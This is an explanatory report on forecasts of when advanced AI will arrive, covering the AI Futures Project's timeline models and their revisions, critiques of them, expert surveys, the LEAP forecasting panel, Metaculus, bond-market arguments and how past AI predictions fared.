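| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
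| AC needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The doubling time matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. The doubling time would still be right if staff exaggerated the gain from AI by the same factor in every survey, but it would be too short if they exaggerated more over time.

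With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been biased toward confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

### How the dates moved

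The group has revised its forecasts four times since publishing *AI 2027*. The table gives the authors' own median dates for automated coding, which include adjustments they made to the model's output. The first row is for a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 2027 | 2030 | |
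| December 2025 | Around the start of 2030 | First half of 2032 | Less help expected from AI before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods added |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The largest delay came from correcting the model rather than from disappointing AI. With every input at its median, the simplest *AI 2027* model produced a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December model produced one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year difference:

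- About two years came from reducing the effect of partial automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research effort would have permanently doubled the growth rate. A bug had also exaggerated the help that AI would give along the way.
- About one year came from including experimental compute, which the old model had ignored.
- About one year came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff.
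- About one year came from other changes to the inputs, mostly those concerning time horizons.

By April the evidence instead suggested faster progress. AI Futures Project switched to METR's revised task suite and added newer AI models. Kokotajlo then shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the time horizon he required for an automated coder (AC) from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that reduction alone would bring AC forward by about six months.

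The August medians moved less, and the forecasts remained very uncertain. Lifland gave AC a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's dates for the same probabilities were January 2027 and April 2030. The revised model also has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast explosion less likely.

### The November surprise

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up was already 1.7-fold.

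The authors responded by filtering the model. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and in those runs the median date for a SAR was February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
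| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labor uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

After considering these results, all the authors forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The methods share assumptions and rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so they are not five independent confirmations.

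Filtering means dropping the possible futures that didn't happen. It is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the model is right and the measurement is accurate, but it can't show that the model is right. A result that was very unlikely under the model is a reason to doubt the model.

Suppose that before November someone thought there was a 70% chance that the model was sound. The sound model gave METR's result a 4% chance. The alternatives, such as a missing cause of progress or an error in the measurement, gave it 20%. After seeing the result, the chance that the model is sound falls to:

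(0.7 × 0.04) ÷ (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 32%

This person would then have reason to place only about a third of their confidence in the filtered date. The rest could go to later or even earlier dates, depending on what the model had missed.

The surviving runs also come from the extremes of distributions that the authors set partly by intuition, so the filter can magnify a careless guess about a 2% possibility that hardly affected the original forecast. In the median surviving run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests this skill, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI tried and failed to get models to invent a training method, which suggests that this kind of taste may not be enough for original research.

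Adding a requirement for a modest 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the filtered dates later. The runs that met it reached 1.7-fold more gradually than many of the others, so they had less momentum. A preliminary search for flaws in the model that might explain this surprising result reached no firm conclusion.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz warned that when progress is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can shift the date greatly. This is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between a February and a September median.

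### Criticisms of the models

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long response to the group's first model. titotal objected mainly to the model's faster-than-exponential curve for time horizons. titotal looked for either a strong theoretical reason for such a curve or a successful test against existing data, and found neither. titotal also showed that several very different predictions could fit the few available measurements.

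Lifland's team accepted some of the criticism. They apologized for publicizing a graph that did not closely match the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, and they dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They had released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended using such models despite their faults.

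The authors kept the faster curve because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. A commenter on AI Futures Project's website, also a physicist, replied that AI could do this without an infinite horizon. A programmer might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI that could reliably complete ten-year projects would already be superhuman, even if its horizon kept doubling at a constant rate.

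Kokotajlo answered by describing a graph of work quality against time spent, with one line for AI and one for a person. AI starts ahead, but the person gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. The time horizon is the point where the lines cross. If AI learns to use extra time as well as a person does, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite, even though the AI's ability is finite. The commenter objected that the gains from giving AI more time usually flatten out. The graph shows how an infinite horizon is possible, but not when AI will reach one.

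The disputed shape of the curve has a large effect on the forecast dates. METR's note reports that changing the one parameter that controls the curve could move AC from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, replacing the faster curve with an exponential one delayed AC by five years under Kokotajlo's other settings. The forecasters later cited this disagreement as a reason for adding the uplift method, which depends less on the curve's shape but relies on employees' reports of their own productivity.

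The group acknowledges that only some of the parameters in both versions of the model come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that a model at least makes those guesses visible, and its website lets readers replace them. Lifland also adds time for mistakes he can't identify. In April 2025 the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030.

Kwa tested whether the complexity mattered by building a version with eight parameters. This version leaves out time horizons and research taste, and assumes AI never automates the last fraction of research. Even so, the median run reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. The date falls after 2036 only when automation is unusually slow and ideas quickly become harder to find.

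Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and took its inputs mostly from educated guesses and other forecasts, so it isn't an independent check on the AI Futures Model. His model does show that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on an infinite time horizon or a burst of superhuman research taste. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows development, or growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and the labs find no breakthroughs or useful new ways to spend their resources. His eight-parameter model can't predict whether that growth will slow, because it takes the growth as given.

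## Asking researchers, forecasters and markets

Even the most detailed timeline models rest partly on their authors' guesses. Surveys, forecasting panels and markets collect guesses from many more people, but somebody has to turn thousands of answers, or a price, into a date, and the method they choose can change that date by decades.

### The largest survey of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The group's *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all of them before METR published its first time horizons in 2025.

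For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts listed everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, found email addresses for 92% of them, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, though researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Nobody can check whether the researchers who did not respond had different views about the future.

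To keep the survey short, the team gave each person only some of the questions. It asked 1,714 people about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 about FAOL, which covers every occupation. It then turned the answers into a date as follows:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, someone might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50.
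2. A computer fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to those three points, so that the respondent has an implied probability for every year.
3. For each year, the researchers average the probabilities from all the curves.
4. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
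| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in the single year between the last two of these rounds, when ChatGPT came out. But a stable average can hide changes of opinion. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed a new group of researchers, who gave 2060, much the same as before. It also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

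The survey's median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. This implies a much slower takeoff than Lifland's forecast of a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of an Automated Coder, even though HLMI is a more demanding milestone and should be closer to superintelligence.

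### Asking for a year or a probability

The team asked half the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point at 17 years, and the second put it at 34. Because the team assigned the two forms at random, the groups should have agreed on average if respondents had settled beliefs.

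The raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, show the same effect before any curve fitting.

| Question in 2023 | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

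One likely cause is that asking for the year when something becomes 90% likely assumes that it will become 90% likely. A skeptic can only object by entering an enormous number, and some did. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The published forecasts combine both forms of the question, so the 2047 date falls between the answers of two groups, which were a generation apart.

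### Why "all tasks" came 69 years before "all jobs"

The survey's dates for when machines will be able to do every task and when they will be able to do every occupation were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than sixty years apart in both earlier rounds. These dates are inconsistent because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so the inconsistency is between different people's answers.

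Part of the gap may arise because respondents confused feasibility with adoption, or because the survey asked them to assume undisturbed scientific progress only for HLMI. Grace and colleagues also point to the order of the questions. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for automating all jobs.

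That can't be the whole explanation, because respondents already gave late dates for ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. The median respondent asked about HLMI gave 30% for the same year, even though HLMI includes everything an AI researcher does and should therefore have the lower probability. Respondents were asked about the AI researcher's job before they were asked about the last job to be automated, so the word "occupation" seems to make people more cautious. Perhaps it makes them think of a colleague with responsibilities and a salary, rather than the test a program might pass that they imagine when they read "task".

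The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it. Extending those rates gave a third estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). This slightly favors the earlier date, but it assumes that the remaining distance is no harder to cover.

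### Curves and averages

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much the statistical choices mattered. The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and some of the fits were very bad. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Most of the fits were acceptable, though, so the combined forecast hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly.

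The choice between mean and median matters more. If five researchers gave FAOL a 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 100% chance of arriving by 2080, the mean would be 40% and the median 5%, and neither would describe a group split into two camps. The real answers for 2080 and 2100 looked much like this, with one cluster near zero and another near certainty. Using the median instead of the mean moves the combined forecast closer to 0% at early dates and closer to 100% at late dates, but barely changes the date at which each question reaches 50%.

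Adamczewski's largest change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and give them equal weight.

| Question | Averaging | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table puts the FAOL date at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

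Adding the FAOL answers made the 80% date seven years earlier than for HLMI alone, even though those answers are later and should have pushed every date back. This happened because the median gives so little weight to the minority who think full automation may never happen. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice and moderate confidence in combining the questions.

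He was most confident that the survey should show how much researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues drew around their forecast shows instead how precisely a large sample estimates the average. Of 20 papers he checked that cited the survey, seven quoted a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL), and six of those quoted only HLMI. As a result, 2047 became known as the researchers' forecast, although the same survey could support a headline of 2073 or 2116.

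### Who gets asked

Different groups also give different answers to the same questions. In each of the survey's first three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those who studied in North America.

The gap between insiders and the public is wider. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 39% of the public and 91% of the staff said yes. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers, though that difference partly reflects the kind of work each group does.

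Anthropic's staff have seen models that the public has not, which is a reason to listen to them. They also chose to work at a company whose founders expected AI to advance quickly, and many of them will be richer if it does. A survey can't separate the influence of their knowledge on their answers from that of self-selection and financial interest.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Researchers know about AI, but few of them practice forecasting. Forecasting panels therefore add people who do, including superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Organizers identify them with a scoring rule, which grades each probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the simplest:

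Brier score = (probability given − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Under the Brier scoring rule, a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

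Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored for decades, until the outcomes are known. A good record of forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event much further away. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had.

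### What the LEAP panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions. The panel answers new questions every month, so the institute can see whether the same people change their minds.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined this as an AI system on commercial sale that meets two conditions:

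- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it beats a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. The definition is easier to meet than HLMI in two ways, because it excludes manual work and allows the machine to cost more than the person.

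The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The institute then asked the panel to assume that AGI would arrive before 2100 and say when. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8, to account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Readers who see only "experts expect AGI by 2050" will therefore think the chance by that year is 50%.

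| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Superforecasters also gave 80% and had a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year was about 40% too.

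The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that, in the panel's late 2025 wave, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, this was no longer true of AGI. Superforecasters had also changed their forecasts more than experts had on a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which the institute had first asked nine months earlier.

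That question used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank as a 7, electricity as an 8, agriculture as a 9 and the rise of humans as a 10. Experts gave AI an average 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. That makes a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, which is one way to describe transformative AI. Yet the answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

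Experts may think AI could transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. Part of the difference also arises because the institute reported means for one question and medians for the other, and a few panelists with very high probabilities raise a mean but barely affect a median.

The panel's near-term answers help to explain its late dates. It forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short. If the task length kept doubling at METR's rate since 2019, the slowest of its estimates, it would reach eight hours by August 2027. Most of the experts must therefore have expected the trend to slow sharply or doubted that it would continue. Anyone who disagrees with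 them has good reason to expect AGI earlier too.

### When the panel is also the judge

Unusually, LEAP's AGI question asked panelists to forecast when more than half of LEAP's own panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than strictly when it would exist. This means the institute doesn't have to write a test that might seem misguided in twenty years, and it can score a question even when no instrument can measure the answer.

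But the forecast then depends on future opinion as well as future technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and then five years of argument about whether it counts should answer 2045. If experts keep raising their standards as AI improves, as people have done with chess and conversation, the panel's date will be later than the date AI meets the written definition. The panel's members may also change.

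The same method led to a mistake in the institute's first report. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked the panelists what percentage of them would, at the end of that year, choose each one as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-winning novels, beat any human software engineer and independently develop cures for cancer. Experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panelists would choose that scenario, but the institute announced that experts gave it a 23% chance of happening.

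A predicted share of votes for an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Imagine two panelists who both predict that 23% of votes will go to "rapid" progress. Ana is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of her colleagues will misjudge it as rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote for "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, which averages to 23%. They give the same answer even though Ana puts the chance of rapid progress at zero and Ben puts it at 23%. Similarly, an election model that predicts a candidate will get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

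titotal, who had earlier criticized the *AI 2027* models, was among those who pressed the point. The institute corrected its report and, according to a note on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. The corrected wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario. It is accurate, but far less useful to anyone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is.

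Critics also objected that having the slow scenario as the lowest option might have suggested to panelists that it was the least they should expect. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level when the survey went out.

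The worry about suggestion is reasonable, because small changes in a question can have very large effects on the answers. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

### Metaculus and the crowd

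Metaculus lets anyone make predictions and update them as often as they like. It scores its users but doesn't pay winnings on ordinary questions. Its main AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses by February 2026, when 80,000 Hours reported a combined forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

The Metaculus question is when a single system will pass four tests. It must convince judges who are trying to expose it that it is human in a two-hour conversation, assemble a complicated model car, score highly on an exam covering many academic subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. The Metaculus date is well before LEAP's, but the two groups are forecasting different events. Passing an exam in dozens of subjects is much easier than outperforming a strong professional in every desk job. However, a system could meet LEAP's definition without being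 able to assemble anything.

In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast was about 50 years away. It then fell steeply, but between early 2025 and February 2026 the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of arrival both moved later by two years. The groups in the table used the same four-part definition, so the definition can't explain the differences between their forecasts. Samotsvety is a team of highly rated forecasters who follow AI closely.

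| Forecasters | When they answered | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk | 2022 | 2048 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 |

The first group answered before ChatGPT was released, which probably explains part of the 19-year gap between the two groups. Selection probably explains some of the rest. 80,000 Hours points out that people who forecast AI on a website in their free time tend to think AI is important, and Samotsvety's members are also interested in AI. The tournament's superforecasters were less interested in AI and knew less about it.

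A betting market on AGI would discourage careless answers, but it would work poorly for distant dates. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2045 if AGI has arrived by then. With interest rates at 5%, a dollar paid in 19 years is worth about 40 cents today, so a trader who thinks AGI is 60% likely should pay only 24 cents. Few people will lock up money for that long to correct a small error in the price. Traders who expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone also have little reason to bet, because the winnings would be of little use to them.

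### What interest rates might reveal

Bond markets avoid some of these problems because investors already trade trillions of dollars of debt that matures in 10, 20 or 30 years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would rise if investors expected transformative AI soon.

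Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow, so lenders must offer savers a higher rate. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has even less reason to save. Transformative AI could therefore push rates up whether it goes well or badly. A standard formula expresses this:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

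θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, impatience is 1% and people expect growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 10%, it is 11%. If they expect ordinary growth but a 5% risk of extinction every year, it is 8%.

When the three economists first made the argument, in January 2023, long-term real rates were far below such levels. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a lot of money. For instance, if real yields rose from 2% to 5%, the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity would fall by 58%, and a trader who had bet against it would collect the difference.

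The argument is strongest against the idea that investors are confident of transformative AI, and much weaker against the idea that they take it seriously. Suppose investors think there is some chance that growth will jump to 10% immediately and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. They should price a 30-year bond at the average of its values in those two futures, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

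| Chance of 10% growth | 30-year real rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | None |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 3.9% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 5.0% | 2.0 points |
| 100% | 11.0% | 8.0 points |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond is worth very little in the high-growth future, so that future hardly affects the average price. A one-in-ten chance of the largest economic change in two centuries would move the rate less than ordinary news about government borrowing often does.

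Real yields on 30-year US government bonds rose by roughly one percentage point between January 2023 and late 2025. In this simple model, that would match a 25% chance of explosive growth. But large government deficits, tighter monetary policy or heavy borrowing to build data centers could explain the rise equally well. Such borrowing raises rates because AI companies need money now, even if nobody expects to be richer later. A further rise of several points, though, would be hard to explain unless investors had changed what they expect from AI.

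Another objection is that the formula treats the whole population as one person whose income grows with the economy. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, ordinary savers should not expect to be better off, and those who fear losing their jobs may save more, which pushes interest rates down. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's conclusion also requires that investors have thought about the question and can afford to act on it. A trader who bet against long-term bonds because of AI might lose money for years before being proved right, and the few people with strong views about AI timelines control only a small part of the world's capital.

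## How past predictions turned out

The founders of AI research expected human-level machines decades too soon, while most people who predicted AI's abilities between 2021 and 2026 underestimated them.

### The first predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the first AI researchers, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. If the Robbins result counts as important, both predictions came true about thirty years late.

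The early forecasts of general ability did worse. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Tasks people find easy, such as recognizing a cup or following a children's story, turned out to be much harder for computers than logic. Programs of the time could already prove textbook theorems in logic, so it had seemed reasonable to expect that they would soon manage these easier tasks too.

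In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, taken from a collection of 257 AI predictions. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. More than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern was much the same for experts and non-experts, and for old predictions that had already failed and newer ones.

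Many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the study could show that experts' predictions resembled other people's, but not that they were equally inaccurate. It also covered only people who had chosen to make a prediction, which probably left out researchers who thought AI was too distant to discuss. Converting a phrase like "within thirty years" into a specific date took some judgment, and the predictors did not all mean the same thing by AI.

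### Researchers' milestones

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about specific milestones as well as human-level AI. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) graded the 2016 and 2022 rounds, which asked about the same 32 milestones in the same words. The table shows some of the median forecasts. The last result is newer than the article.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Result |
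|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no single correct answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

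The 2016 survey group did well, with only the Angry Birds milestone falling outside their 90% range. AI reached six milestones earlier than they expected and missed the expected dates for six others. The 2022 group did badly. They gave future dates for several things AI had already done, including winning at poker. ChatGPT came out three months after their survey and passed five more milestones, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

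Alexander suspects that respondents in both survey rounds chose a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. He compares this to Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always about thirty years away. If people always say "six years" for a moderately hard problem, they will look brilliant when the breakthrough is six years away and foolish when it is three months away. Between the two rounds, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, about half as much as if respondents had given the same number of years each time.

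His count for 2022 is weaker evidence that the researchers were biased than it appears. Nine milestones came early and none came late, but the earliest median forecast on the list was 2024, so none could have been late when he graded the forecasts in 2023. The ChatGPT result is better evidence because it does not depend on when he graded them.

### Benchmarks and Olympiad gold

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt began a contest to forecast AI's scores on several benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters hired through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the forecasts of Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still predicted scores that were too low.

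Superforecasters made the same mistake in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

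| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

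The Olympiad is an annual contest for high school students. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI in mathematics, reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, enough for silver, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the superforecasters' estimate of 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' estimate of 8.6% scores 0.84. An uninformed estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25.

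Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as weapons and energy, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who expect little change do well on those questions. Two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. A forecaster could therefore score well overall in this tournament and still score poorly on AI.

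The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, even though they had underestimated another new technology, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. The machines removed about 0.01 million tons in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

### A survey that got 2025 mostly right

AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asked readers at the end of 2024 to make forecasts for 2025. The 421 respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI helped analyze the results.

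| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
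| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect because of lucky timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so AI had passed their end-of-2025 forecast before 2025 began.

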